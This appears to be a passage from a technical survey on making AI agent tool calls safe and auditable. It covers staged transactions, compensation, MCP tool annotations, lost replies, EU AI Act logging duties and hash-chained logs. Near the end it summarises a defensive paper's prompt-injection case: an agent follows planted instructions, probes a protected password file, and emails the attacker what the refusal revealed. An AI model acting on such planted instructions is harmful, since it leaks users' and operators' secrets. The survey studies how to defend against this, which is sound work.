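*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also stages effects, but mainly to catch tasks in which each call looks harmless but the calls are harmful together. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log file that contains a secret key, summarizes the file, and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Reading logs and notifying the team are both normal, but together they may publish the key.

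Cordon treats the task as one transaction with three phases:

1. **Prepare.** Local changes go into a shadow copy of the agent's files. The agent sees its own changes there, but nobody else does. Messages, payments and other outside effects go into a list called the outbox. Cordon also records which results each change or message came from.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the whole task against the user's current intent, the authority the agent has received, and the operator's policy.
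3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the approved effects. Otherwise it discards the shadow copy, cancels the outbox and seals an audit record.

For the transfer to Bob, the user's intent would be to pay him 500 dollars, and the authority would be a time-limited approval for that action and recipient. A policy could forbid payments to account numbers found in incoming e-mail. Cordon could apply that policy even if the model had copied the account number into a summary, because it records where the number came from.

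In one of the paper's test cases, which resembles the Replit deletion, a cleanup command stays inside its permitted folder but deletes far more files than the policy allows. The files disappear only from the shadow copy, and Cordon aborts. Cordon could have protected Lemkin's database in the same way only if someone had connected the database to the shadow copy. When Cordon can't reverse or observe an operation, it either blocks the call or records that the effect is outside its protection.

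Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent carried out the forbidden effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The same team designed the workflows, the policies and the imitations of other products, so the perfect score mainly shows that Cordon's rules cover the risks they were written for. On ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it, scoring 90.0% against 87.5% on a subset of τ-bench and 100% in both cases on a subset of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench.

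The risky workflows took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon. With Cordon, they took 31.4 seconds when the tester approved every risky action, including the wait for approval, and 23.6 seconds when the tester rejected them, because the agent stopped early. These figures don't measure how much time Cordon adds to a harmless task, but its control steps took 22 to 23% of the running time, excluding the wait for approval.

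In 15 trials with deliberately failed steps, Cordon undid local file changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. An ordinary restore with Git left a median of 73 differences, partly because Git ignores files it doesn't track. A more thorough Git cleanup succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials.

### Robust Agent Compensation: acting first

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), lets every tool run immediately and undoes its effects only if the workflow fails. RAC writes a "pending" entry before each call and updates it afterwards. After an error, it retries the call if the fault looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it compensates for all completed steps, starting with the latest.

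This order suits bookings better than payments. If the bank pays Bob but the reply gets lost, a retry is safe only with the same idempotency key. An alternative tool is worse, because a second payment service would not recognize the first one's key. The rollback can also miss the payment, because RAC marks a call that returned an error as "failed" and the published procedure describes the rollback's input as completed actions. If the software follows that description, Bob keeps his 500 dollars after the rollback, and the log lists the transfer as failed.

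The developer or the tool's description can specify which tool compensates for another. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to identify one. If RAC finds no compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default because harmless commands, such as one that prints text, have no compensating tool either. But the same rule treats sending an e-mail as harmless, and it would treat deleting a database that way if no restore tool existed.

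Perera and colleagues mainly criticize SagaLLM, a system that Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025. SagaLLM has a language model plan the whole workflow in advance, including the compensations. Perera and colleagues object that the model can invent a wrong compensation, and that an unexpected failure sends the system back to planning. In one test with a machine that had broken down permanently, SagaLLM made 10 new plans, used 5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

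The comparison has weaknesses. SagaLLM's published code failed to run, so Perera and colleagues repaired it themselves, and they ran each problem only three times. In most of the tests, RAC also relied on a language model to find compensations, which they criticize in SagaLLM.

In the test closest to a real compensation problem, the agent has to book flights for three people, then cancel the first two bookings when the third fails. With the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in 2 of 3 runs and SagaLLM in 1 of 3. Both failed all three runs with the stronger GPT-5.4. RAC was much cheaper than SagaLLM on most of the harder problems, but these results don't support relying on it to undo earlier actions every time.

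### What an abort leaves behind

None of these systems manages single-use credentials for payments, so the state of the credential after an abort depends on when the enforcement point consumes it. If it consumes the credential when the agent calls the transfer tool, an abort uses up the approval without a transfer being made. If it waits until the held transfer is released, an abort leaves the credential unused. In CapLease's terms, the slot would remain Issued until release, so the user could still cancel. Two workflows might then queue transfers under the same approval, but only the first transfer released could claim the slot. The approval must also stay valid long enough for the workflow to finish.

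| Design | Credential after an abort | Record after an abort | If a compensation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | unspent for a held transfer, spent for a reservation | a result for each effect | marks the effect unresolved and alerts the operator |
| Cordon | unspent for a held transfer | sealed record of changes, approvals and outside effects | keeps the details for a person to resolve |
| RAC | spent | status of each call, possibly wrong after a lost reply | stops the rollback and reports the error |

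The first two rows assume that the enforcement point consumes the credential at release. In Cordon, the user would probably have to approve again anyway, because each approval is tied to one transaction. Approving again is safe as long as the transfer never left the outbox.

A spent credential should stay spent even if a compensation succeeds. If Bob returns the 500 dollars and the system makes the credential valid again, a copy of it could trigger another payment. The log should keep the transfer and add the refund as a separate entry.

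To test whether Atomix reports failed compensations correctly, Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of compensations fail across 600 trials. Its reports matched the true result every time. With the reporting feature off, 36 workflows with leftover effects appeared clean. The operator can see from an accurate report which booking still needs attention, although the hotel remains booked. In RAC's published procedure, the first failed compensation ends the rollback, so if the hotel refuses to cancel, RAC would never try to refund a flight booked before it.

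A policy engine can order a rollback as well as refuse an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists rollback as one of six possible interventions, along with pausing and asking a person. A rollback can reverse only the effects that the tool can still undo.

Staging also leaves a risk at release, because a crash after the transfer goes out can still hide its outcome. Cordon records what is known about the attempt and resends the transfer only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. If a workflow contains two irreversible effects, the first may go out before the second fails, and no software on the agent's side can fully prevent this.

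### When the agent needs a reply

Some tasks can't wait for a commit. If an agent negotiates a price by e-mail, it needs the supplier's answer before it can choose its next step, so the system can't hold back the first message. Ligatti and his colleagues recognized the same limit in monitors that delay actions.

Atomix avoids part of the problem by running reversible calls immediately, so the agent gets real results, such as the hotel's confirmation number, instead of placeholders. Bufferable and irreversible calls still have to wait, but in many workflows the irreversible ones can come last, as the confirmation e-mail does. Given a placeholder, the model may also tell the user that it has paid Bob when the transfer is still queued. The adapter should therefore reply that no money has moved.

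Some services let a caller reserve something and later confirm or cancel it. A card payment, for example, can begin as a hold on the money. The agent then learns whether the payment is likely to succeed, and aborting the workflow only requires releasing the hold. However, a hold can expire before the workflow commits.

If an effect can't be reversed and the agent needs the reply to it before continuing, the engineer has to split the workflow at that point. Suppose a supplier ships goods only after receiving 500 dollars. The first transaction ends with the payment, and the second begins with the bank's confirmation. Before the payment, the system can run every check that doesn't depend on the supplier and ask the user to approve. After the payment, an abort can cancel the remaining steps but can't recover the money. An email conversation needs such a split at every message, so staging protects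 it very little. The operator has to rely on limits to what the agent may write and to whom.

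## The Model Context Protocol: what a tool tells the agent about its effects

Atomix and Cordon can hold back or undo an effect only if someone has described it correctly. The engineers who run the agent usually have to write these descriptions themselves for each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives tool providers a standard place to describe their tools. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and the US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services.

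In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the software on the agent's side that calls them. For the transfer to Bob, the payment service would run a server with a tool called `transfer`, and the enforcement point would act as the client. The client requests a list of tools, which contains each tool's name, inputs and any annotations its developer added.

### Four hints about a tool

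Four of the annotations describe what a tool does to the world:

| Annotation | Question | If omitted | For the payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | no | no |
| `destructiveHint` | Can it destroy something, rather than only add? | yes | debatable, since it only adds a payment |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same inputs? | no | only if the inputs include a key |
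| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties? | yes | yes |

A client that follows the protocol's defaults treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous. A client might skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. But a developer can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project therefore calls all annotations hints, and requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The project advises using hints for things like dialogs and enforcing guarantees elsewhere, for example in the runtime, the software that runs the agent.

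An operator who trusts a payment service with money can probably trust its annotations too, but no annotation identifies which input is the idempotency key, which is what the enforcement point most needs to know. A payment tool needs this key to distinguish a retry from a new payment. If the service labels `transfer` idempotent and the only inputs are the amount, the payee and the account, then either the label is wrong or the service will treat June's 500 dollars to Bob as a repeat of May's and not pay him. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a developer can declare the key only in the tool's input schema, the formal description of its inputs. An enforcement point that doesn't recognize the key there will leave the model to fill it in, and the model may generate a new key for a retry, as happened in two of Li's runs.

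### A lost reply under the July 2026 revision

The current revision of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no idempotency key and no new annotation. The revision also removes a client's ability to reconnect and collect messages it missed. If the connection breaks, the reply is now lost, and the client has to send the call again as a new request with a new identifier.

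The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which covers connections over the web, also requires the server to treat a closed connection as a cancellation. The transfer to Bob could then go wrong as follows:

1. The enforcement point sends the transfer as request 1.
2. The payment service moves the money.
3. The connection breaks before the reply arrives. The service treats this as a cancellation and may not send anything more about request 1, although Bob already has his money.
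4. The enforcement point sends the transfer again as request 2. If the two requests share no key, the service has no reliable way to recognize the repeat, and Bob gets 1,000 dollars.

The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends that clients set a time limit on every request and cancel when it runs out. Over the web, they cancel by closing the connection. The payment service therefore can't distinguish whether the user pressed "cancel", the enforcement point timed out, or a cable failed. It may also ignore a cancellation if it has finished the work or can't stop it.

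Another change affects single-use credentials. When a tool needs an answer from the user partway through a call, such as a confirmation, the server now returns the question, and the client resends the original call with the answer attached (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A payment tool could return "Pay Bob 500 dollars?" on the first call and pay him on the second. An enforcement point that consumed the credential on the first call would refuse the second, so it has to recognize both calls as parts of one transfer.

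The July revision also tightens authorization, for example by requiring a client to use its credentials only with the authorization server that issued them. This prevents some mix-ups between servers, but it doesn't make any credential single-use. The NSA had noted in May that authorization was optional in MCP, that the protocol set no rules on token reuse, and that it left audit logging to implementers. The list of changes includes no duty to keep an audit record, but it does include conventions for passing trace identifiers with a request. These would help an auditor match an entry in the enforcement point's log with one at the payment service, if both keep logs.

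### Tasks

A server can answer a slow call with a task, a stored record of the work that the client can check later. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025) introduced tasks as an experiment, and the July revision moved them into an optional extension. If the payment service turns the transfer into a task, it must store the task durably before returning its identifier. The enforcement point saves the identifier and checks the task's status until the task ends. If the enforcement point crashes before then, it can restart and use the saved identifier to find out what happened to the payment.

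This helps only if the client receives the identifier. Trofimov and Novikov observe that if the reply containing it is lost, the client again doesn't know the outcome, just one request earlier. In the experimental version, the client could at least ask for a list of tasks. The extension removes that command because a server often can't determine which tasks belong to which client.

The Model Context Protocol project's design document for the extension contains three more rules that matter for an audit:

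- A task can end as "completed" even if the tool returned an error, because "failed" is reserved for errors in the protocol itself. The enforcement point has to read the result before it logs that Bob has his money.
- The server may delete a task after its lifetime ends. A later query then finds nothing, even if the payment went through.
- The server must acknowledge a cancellation but doesn't have to stop the work. The client may delete its own record of the task as soon as it asks for the cancellation. An enforcement point should keep that record, since the transfer may still go out.

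### Eight errors in three families

Trofimov and Novikov catalogue what can go wrong when a caller knows this little about a tool. Because they separate events in the world from the caller's observations, they can define each error as a pattern in the combined history. In their notation, `attempt` is a call, `externalize` is an effect in the world, `observe` is what the caller learns, and `cmp` is a compensation. Applied to Bob, the first three patterns are:

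```
Duplicated effect
attempt(a1, pay_Bob)
externalize(a1, e1)       Bob receives 500 dollars
observe(a1, unknown)      the reply never arrives
attempt(a2, pay_Bob)      the caller tries again
externalize(a2, e2)       Bob receives another 500 dollars

Missing effect
attempt(a1, pay_Bob)      the request never arrives
observe(a1, unknown)
commit(order)             the caller assumes that Bob has his money

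Orphaned compensation
attempt(a1, pay_Bob)      the request never arrives
observe(a1, unknown)
cmp(c1, a1)               the caller orders a refund
externalize(c1, refund)   a refund for a payment that never happened
```

All three begin with an unknown outcome and differ in what the caller does next. "Missing effect" is a narrow category. It excludes cases where an agent forgets to pay Bob, which is bad planning, and cases where the caller knows that the payment failed and commits anyway, which is a fault in the caller's own software.

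Trofimov and Novikov count a blind refund as an error even if Bob received the money and the refund leaves every balance correct, because the caller was guessing the outcome. A refund tool that first checks whether the payment took place is acceptable because the refund then depends on what happened, even though the caller still doesn't know the outcome.

The other five errors can occur even when every reply arrives:

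| Family | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Residue | a cancelled trip leaves a non-refundable flight booked |
| Workflow | Premature effect | a job offer goes out, then the manager refuses approval |
| Workflow | Contaminated speculation | invitations name a room whose reservation another branch of the work then cancels |
| Interaction | Conflicting effects | two coding agents publish incompatible changes to the same file |
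| Interaction | Phantom compensation | a supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws |

Trofimov and Novikov conjecture, but haven't proved, that every loss of control in their model falls into one of the families. A caller that doesn't know a call's outcome can create a new risk in three ways: by repeating the call, committing or compensating. An effect can conflict with its workflow by surviving when it shouldn't, happening too early, or depending on something that disappears. Outside the workflow, it can interact with another managed execution or an independent party.

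The catalogue's eight errors do not include workflows that never finish or wrong tool descriptions, which did the most damage in Xu and colleagues' tests of CapLease. The catalogue also covers effects rather than audit records, so a system could avoid all eight errors and still have an empty log.

### Why an unknown outcome has no safe answer

Trofimov and Novikov derive four limits on what a caller can achieve with tools that it can only call. The first applies when a tool offers no way to establish whether a call took effect. Suppose the reply to Bob's transfer is missing. The caller has five options:

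| Caller's choice | If Bob was paid | If Bob was not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | **Bob is paid twice** | Bob is paid once, if the retry works |
| Commit | correct | **the payment is missing** |
| Compensate | balances are correct, by luck | **a refund without a payment** |
| Abort without compensating | **Bob keeps the money** | correct |
| Wait | the workflow stays open | the workflow stays open |

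The caller has the same information in both columns, so it has to make the same choice in both. Each of the first four choices causes an error in one column. Waiting causes no error, but the workflow never ends. Asking a person is also waiting, unless the person can check the payment service's records, in which case the service does offer a way to establish the outcome.

Trofimov and Novikov leave formal proofs of the limits to future work and cite a 1987 database textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman for the classical results. The two generals problem is a well-known relative of this limit. Two generals will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. No fixed number of messages can make each general certain that the other will attack. Suppose a plan worked with the fewest possible messages. The last messenger might be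 captured, so the plan would have to work without that message, but then it would need one message fewer than the minimum.

An idempotency key makes retrying safe, which is how CapLease recovers from a lost reply. But this uncertainty could still last past any fixed deadline, because every reply could get lost.

### Conflicts, reactions and several payments at once

Another limit concerns effects whose sequence matters. Suppose two agents read the same order file. One e-mails the customer that the goods will ship on Monday, and the other that the order is cancelled. The customer will probably believe whichever message arrives last. If the agents had edited a file instead, a program could undo one edit and reapply it to the other's version. An e-mail can't be unsent, so there is no general way to repair the conflict afterwards. Both agents need to be required to act through a mediator that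 puts their actions in sequence before releasing them.

Two effects commute if they lead to the same result in either order, in which case they need no mediator. Whether they commute can depend on the state of the resource they affect. Payments of 500 dollars to Bob and 300 dollars to a supplier commute if the account holds 800 dollars, but if it holds only 600, whichever payment is made first prevents the other. A rule given to one agent can't determine whether the payments commute, so that declaration has to come from the resource, in this case the account.

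A compensation also can't undo what outsiders have already done in response to an effect. For example, the supplier may act on an offer before the agent withdraws it. The supplier isn't part of the system and hasn't agreed to any protocol, so the operator can control only whether and when the supplier sees the offer.

The last limit applies to irreversible effects at different tools. Suppose a purchase requires paying Bob 500 dollars from one bank and a supplier 300 dollars from another. If the caller crashes after paying Bob and the second bank then permanently refuses, committing the purchase leaves the supplier unpaid, while aborting it leaves Bob with money he shouldn't have. Sending both requests at once wouldn't help, because one bank could still accept and the other refuse.

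Database researchers call this the atomic commitment problem, and the usual solution is two-phase commit. A coordinator asks each participant to prepare, which means recording in durable storage a promise that it can complete its part. If all promise, the coordinator tells them to commit. Otherwise it tells them to abort. For the purchase, both banks would have to reserve the money and keep their promises through a crash. A bank that had promised and then lost contact with the coordinator couldn't decide alone, so it would have to keep the money reserved. Few outside companies would let a customer's agent tie up their systems without a time limit.

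### What 98,291 tools declare

Trofimov and Novikov also measured how developers use the four annotations. On 27 July 2026, they copied MCP's official registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. They skipped about half because those servers had no address reachable over the network, and examining them would have meant running unknown software. They requested the tool list from each of the other 9,234 without calling any tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291, and most of the rest failed to connect.

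A single publisher, registered as pipeworx-io, supplied 1,274 of the responding servers and 44,227 of the tools, or 45.0%. All its tools have all four annotations. This changes most of the results:

| Share of tools | All tools | Without this publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Labelled read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
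| No annotation | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Declare a destructive operation | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Without the one publisher, barely half of the tools have any annotation, although the first column suggests that most developers describe their tools in full. The publisher's most common combination of labels looks like a template, so even a full set of four labels may not reflect a developer's judgement about that tool. There is some evidence of judgement elsewhere, where 76.7% of servers with several tools and at least one annotation do not label all their tools the same way.

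The 3.1% figure is stable, but it doesn't measure how many tools can destroy something. `destructiveHint` has no meaning on a read-only tool, and only 12.9% of tools both set it and are declared not read-only. A client that follows MCP's defaults also has to treat every tool without annotations as potentially destructive. These tools and the ones declared destructive make up at least 29% of the tools.

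Tools may also behave better than their annotations suggest. A payment service might recognize repeated transfers by its own rules or accept a key that its developer never mentioned. Trofimov and Novikov read only the declarations, so they can't estimate how often this happens. An enforcement point can't safely rely on a protection that the developer hasn't declared, so an engineer has to read the service's documentation or test the tool.

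The same work must be repeated for every system that calls the tool. Trofimov and Novikov reviewed six runtimes and designs, including Atomix, Cordon and Robust Agent Compensation, and found that these systems rely on descriptions written for a particular runtime and that none covers all eight errors.

### What a payment tool would have to offer

MCP's annotations can't fully express any of the capabilities that would rule out the eight errors. A developer can still provide many of them through ordinary tools and inputs:

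| The tool offers | The caller can then | Errors it can avoid | Support in MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key that it honours | repeat the transfer and get the first result | duplicates; also the other two unknown-outcome errors, if the tool returns the result | an ordinary input, with no standard label |
| A status query | find out what happened before acting | missing payments and blind refunds | tasks, if the identifier arrives |
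| A hold with an expiry time | reserve the money, then confirm or release it | premature payments and residue | a separate tool |
| A prepare step | get a promise from every service before any of them pays | half-finished purchases | a separate tool, with no standard protocol |

Each works only under certain conditions. A service that only ignored a repeated key would prevent a duplicate, but the caller still wouldn't know whether the first attempt had succeeded. A status query needs an identifier that the caller knew before it sent the transfer. A reply of "not found" must also mean that the transfer will never happen, even if the request is still on its way. The service could ensure this by refusing any request more than a minute old. A caller who waited longer than that before asking could then rely on the answer.

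For the remaining errors, the caller needs stable identifiers to track which effects depend on which, a mediator for conflicting effects, and control over what outsiders can see.

An operator who runs both the client and the server can describe such features in `_meta`, a field for custom data. The Model Context Protocol project recommends trying out new annotations there before proposing them for the standard. Ordinary clients will ignore a custom field, so this doesn't help the payment service's other customers.

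An engineer could also split the payment into two tools. The July revision recommends that servers track work with handles, which are identifiers that the server creates and the client passes back as an input. `draft_transfer` would store "500 dollars to Bob" and return a handle without moving any money. `confirm_transfer` would make the payment, and confirming the same handle again would only return the first result. If the reply to the draft got lost, the enforcement point could create another draft and let the first one expire. If the reply to the confirmation got lost, it could confirm the same handle again. A task identifier gives less protection, because the service may already be paying Bob when it sends the identifier. Even with handles, a model could create two drafts and confirm both, so the enforcement point has to tie the user's approval to one handle and save that handle in durable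 state before it confirms.

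## The EU AI Act: the legal duty to keep logs

MCP leaves it to developers whether to keep an audit log. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 makes logging a legal duty for some AI systems. The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 12 requires a logging function, which the provider must build. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs the system generates.

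### Which systems, and from when

The duty applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, Annex III lists sensitive uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also lists biometrics, migration and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

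For the Annex III uses, the logging articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect. This regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, leaves the wording of the three articles alone but changes their dates:

| High-risk system | When the logging articles apply |
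|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | from 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before its date | only after a significant change to its design |
| Already on the market, for use by public authorities | by 2 August 2030 in any case |

The third row leaves a large gap, because a company that lawfully sells the first unit of a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers without the logging function.

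The Commission can further limit the logging duties in Articles 12 and 19 for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

The European Union gave the late arrival of technical standards for high-risk systems as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one referenced in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the Act. The Omnibus's recitals give no date for a standard on logging, and until one appears, engineers have to work from the general wording of Article 12. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on Articles 12 and 26, which could settle some questions of interpretation.

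### A duty to be able to log

The European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces the central sentence, under which high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logging function has to be able to record events that are relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
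- helping the provider monitor the system after its sale;
- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

The article requires systems to have a logging function, but it doesn't guarantee that every action leaves a record or specify what the system should do if a write to the log fails. Vault, for example, has a complete audit function but logs nothing until an operator switches it on.

The duties to keep logs don't close this gap, because they cover only entries the system has generated. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period, and financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial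 law already requires.

Both articles also apply only to logs that the company controls. If a reply is lost, the bank's books would show whether Bob has his money, but neither the provider nor the deployer controls those books. Other laws may require the bank to keep that record, but these articles don't require it to share the record with the agent's operator.

Even when logs exist, companies may find it hard to provide them. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner writes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the AI systems concerned.

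### The transfer under Article 12

An agent that only sends money its user has approved doesn't obviously fall under any Annex III use, so the Act may not require a log of the transfer to Bob. To test the Act's wording, suppose instead that Bob has applied for a public benefit, and a high-risk system assesses his claim and then pays him the 500 dollars.

| Event | Wording of Article 12 | A reasonable interpretation |
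|---|---|---|
| An official cancels before the call goes out | no mention | relevant if cancellations could point to a fault, such as repeated wrong payments |
| The bank's reply never arrives | no mention | relevant, because somebody has to find out whether Bob has his money |
| The log fails | no mention | the system may continue, unless its instructions for use require it to stop |

The interpretations in the right-hand column rest mainly on the third purpose, because a deployer can hardly monitor a payment system without knowing which payments are unresolved. The first purpose helps less, because the Act here covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a second payment of 500 dollars may not pose such a risk. A regulator could also read the Act more strictly and argue that a payment system that loses track of its payments lacks the traceability "appropriate to the intended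 purpose of the system" that Article 12 requires.

Where the Act does list events, the list has similar gaps. A system that uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance must be able to record the start and end of each use, the database it searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The start time could serve as an intent record and the end time as an outcome record. But the list doesn't cover a search that crashes and so has no end time, and it doesn't require the system to record input data for searches that find no match.

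Engineers may also log the wrong events. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for developers, interprets Article 12 as calling for an inference log, which records each time the model produces an output. In the case of Bob's benefit, such a log would contain the model's request to pay him. The enforcement point's refusal of that request, or the bank's payment, would happen after the inference and need a separate entry.

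### Three entries in a hash chain

The company that keeps the log may later want to change it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short value, and in practice a different text gives a different value. In a hash-chained log, the hash of each entry covers both its own text and the hash of the entry before. Here is a log of Bob's transfer, with invented four-character hashes in place of real ones, which are much longer:

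| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about to send 500 dollars to Bob, key 81 | 0000 | 3f1a |
| 2 | no reply from the bank, outcome unknown | 3f1a | 9c07 |
| 3 | bank's books show one transfer under key 81 | 9c07 | e52d |

If somebody changes "500" to "50" in entry 1, that entry's hash changes. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 3f1a, so an auditor who recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch.

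An editor with full access to the log can repair the break by recomputing all three hashes. The forged chain is then consistent, but it ends in a different value, say 71c6. An auditor can detect the change only with a copy of e52d made beforehand and kept out of the editor's reach. The auditor can also use the copy to detect the removal of entry 3, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. The copy doesn't protect entries added later, so if the auditor takes one every hour, an editor can still rewrite up to the last hour of entries.

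Now suppose the enforcement point pays Bob a second time and crashes before logging the payment. The chain still has three entries, every hash is correct, and the last hash matches the auditor's copy. The auditor can use the chain to prove that the entries are unaltered, but not to detect a payment that was never logged.

### Finding the entry that nobody wrote

Sequence numbers reveal some missing entries. If the log contains calls 1 and 3, the auditor knows to ask about call 2. This works only if each call gets its number before it is logged, from a component it can't bypass. If the log assigns numbers as it writes entries, an unrecorded call leaves no gap. A missing last entry also leaves no gap until a later call is logged, unless the auditor can check the highest number the component has issued.

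Anchoring means giving the latest hash, and preferably the latest sequence number, to someone outside the company. A customer could hold them, or the company could publish them in a ledger that nobody can edit. This provides an outside record of the log's state at that time, but it doesn't cover events that were missing from the log.

An auditor needs evidence from the other party to find a payment that the agent's side never recorded. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, designed this kind of matching for language model users' bills. An agent's calls often go through a broker, which chooses a company to run the model. Suppose the user authorized two calls, A and B, at the same price, but the broker lists A's receipt twice and leaves out B's. Each receipt is genuine and the total is right, so checking the receipts one at a time finds nothing wrong.

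In their system, TokenProv, the broker and the model company both sign a record when the company accepts a call. Anyone who holds such a record can send it directly to the auditor, without going through the broker. The auditor then requires, for every call c,

```
receipts(c) = 1   if there is a signed acceptance of c
receipts(c) = 0   otherwise
```

A has two receipts and B has none, so the bill fails. The rule also covers calls that fail or abort after the company has accepted them. Retries get new identifiers but stay linked to the first attempt, so the auditor can count them against the user's limit.

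In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attacks that carried valid signatures, and the system handled 94.4% to 107.4% as many requests as one without these checks. The guarantees that Du and colleagues prove depend on the evidence the auditor can obtain. If everyone who has a record of a call withholds it, the auditor has no records of that call to match.

For Bob's transfer, the auditor would compare the operator's log with the bank's books, using the idempotency key to distinguish one payment of 500 dollars from another:

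| Operator's log | Bank's books | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, outcome unknown | one transfer | Bob has his money, and the entry can be completed |
| Intent, outcome unknown | no transfer | Bob is unpaid, if the request can no longer arrive |
| No entry | one transfer | somebody paid Bob without a record |
| No entry | no transfer | nothing happened, or an attempt stopped before it reached the bank |

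Matching can't help in the last row, because an attempt that the user aborted or the enforcement point refused leaves no receipt at the bank. The agent's side has to record it.

### Logging refusals, and refusing without a record

A refused call can matter to an investigation even though it was never carried out. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that follows planted instructions and tries to read a protected password file. The enforcement point refuses with the message "permission denied". The agent learns from this that the file exists and emails that fact to the attacker. A log of only the permitted calls would contain just the email, which looks harmless.

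Chinaei's system, ARM, records every decision, including refusals, in a hash-chained log. It also marks the next call after a refusal as possibly influenced by that refusal, since nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly. In a small test, ARM blocked all three attacks, while a simpler system that tracked only returned data missed them. Chinaei says that tampering with any entry invalidates the chain. This holds against the attackers the paper considers, who can only plant text for the agent to read. But an administrator of the log could change an entry and recompute the chain without detection, unless somebody else holds the latest hash.

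Das (2026), in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, makes a record a condition of acting. One component checks the proposed call, commits evidence about it, and only then issues a single-use authority tied to the exact arguments. The component that runs the tool refuses any call without a valid authority. If the proof for Bob's transfer is missing, the money stays where it is. (Das writes of "evidence" and "authority" where Coetzee's draft uses the word "receipt".)

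Das's procedure writes evidence of the result only after the tool has run, so a crash can still prevent that evidence from being written. It also treats using up the authority and calling the tool as one indivisible step, which isn't possible with an outside bank. The companion draft, *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026), requires a retry after the authority is used up to fetch the original result or count as a new act. A new act would need a limit like CapLease's to avoid paying Bob twice.

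Like Coetzee's proposal, these documents are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards. They expire after six months at most, and the Internet Engineering Task Force says in its notice that it is inappropriate to cite them other than as "work in progress". A company that followed them might build a better log, but it would gain no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

### What a fine adds

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* gives the maximum fine for breaching the duties that the Act lists for operators, including providers and deployers, as 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For firms somewhat larger than small and medium-sized ones, the Omnibus caps the fine at the lower figure, so such a firm with a turnover of 100 million euros would face at most 3 million.

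The prospect of a fine gives a company a reason to pay for a second log server, or for someone to check unresolved entries every day. It also makes an organization answerable for a duty that no monitor can guarantee. But a fine can't recreate a lost record. An investigator still has to ask the bank what happened, and if the bank has deleted its records, perhaps nobody will ever find out. A fine also doesn't return a second 500 dollars that Bob has spent. Fines that the EU's AI Office imposes go to the EU budget.

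Fines can also give a company a reason to hide its failures. It might delete an embarrassing log entry, which an auditor can detect with a copy of the latest hash stored outside the company. It might also design the system to record fewer events. That is harder to punish because, for most systems, Article 12 does not list the events to record, so a regulator would have to show that the missing ones were relevant to one of the article's three purposes.
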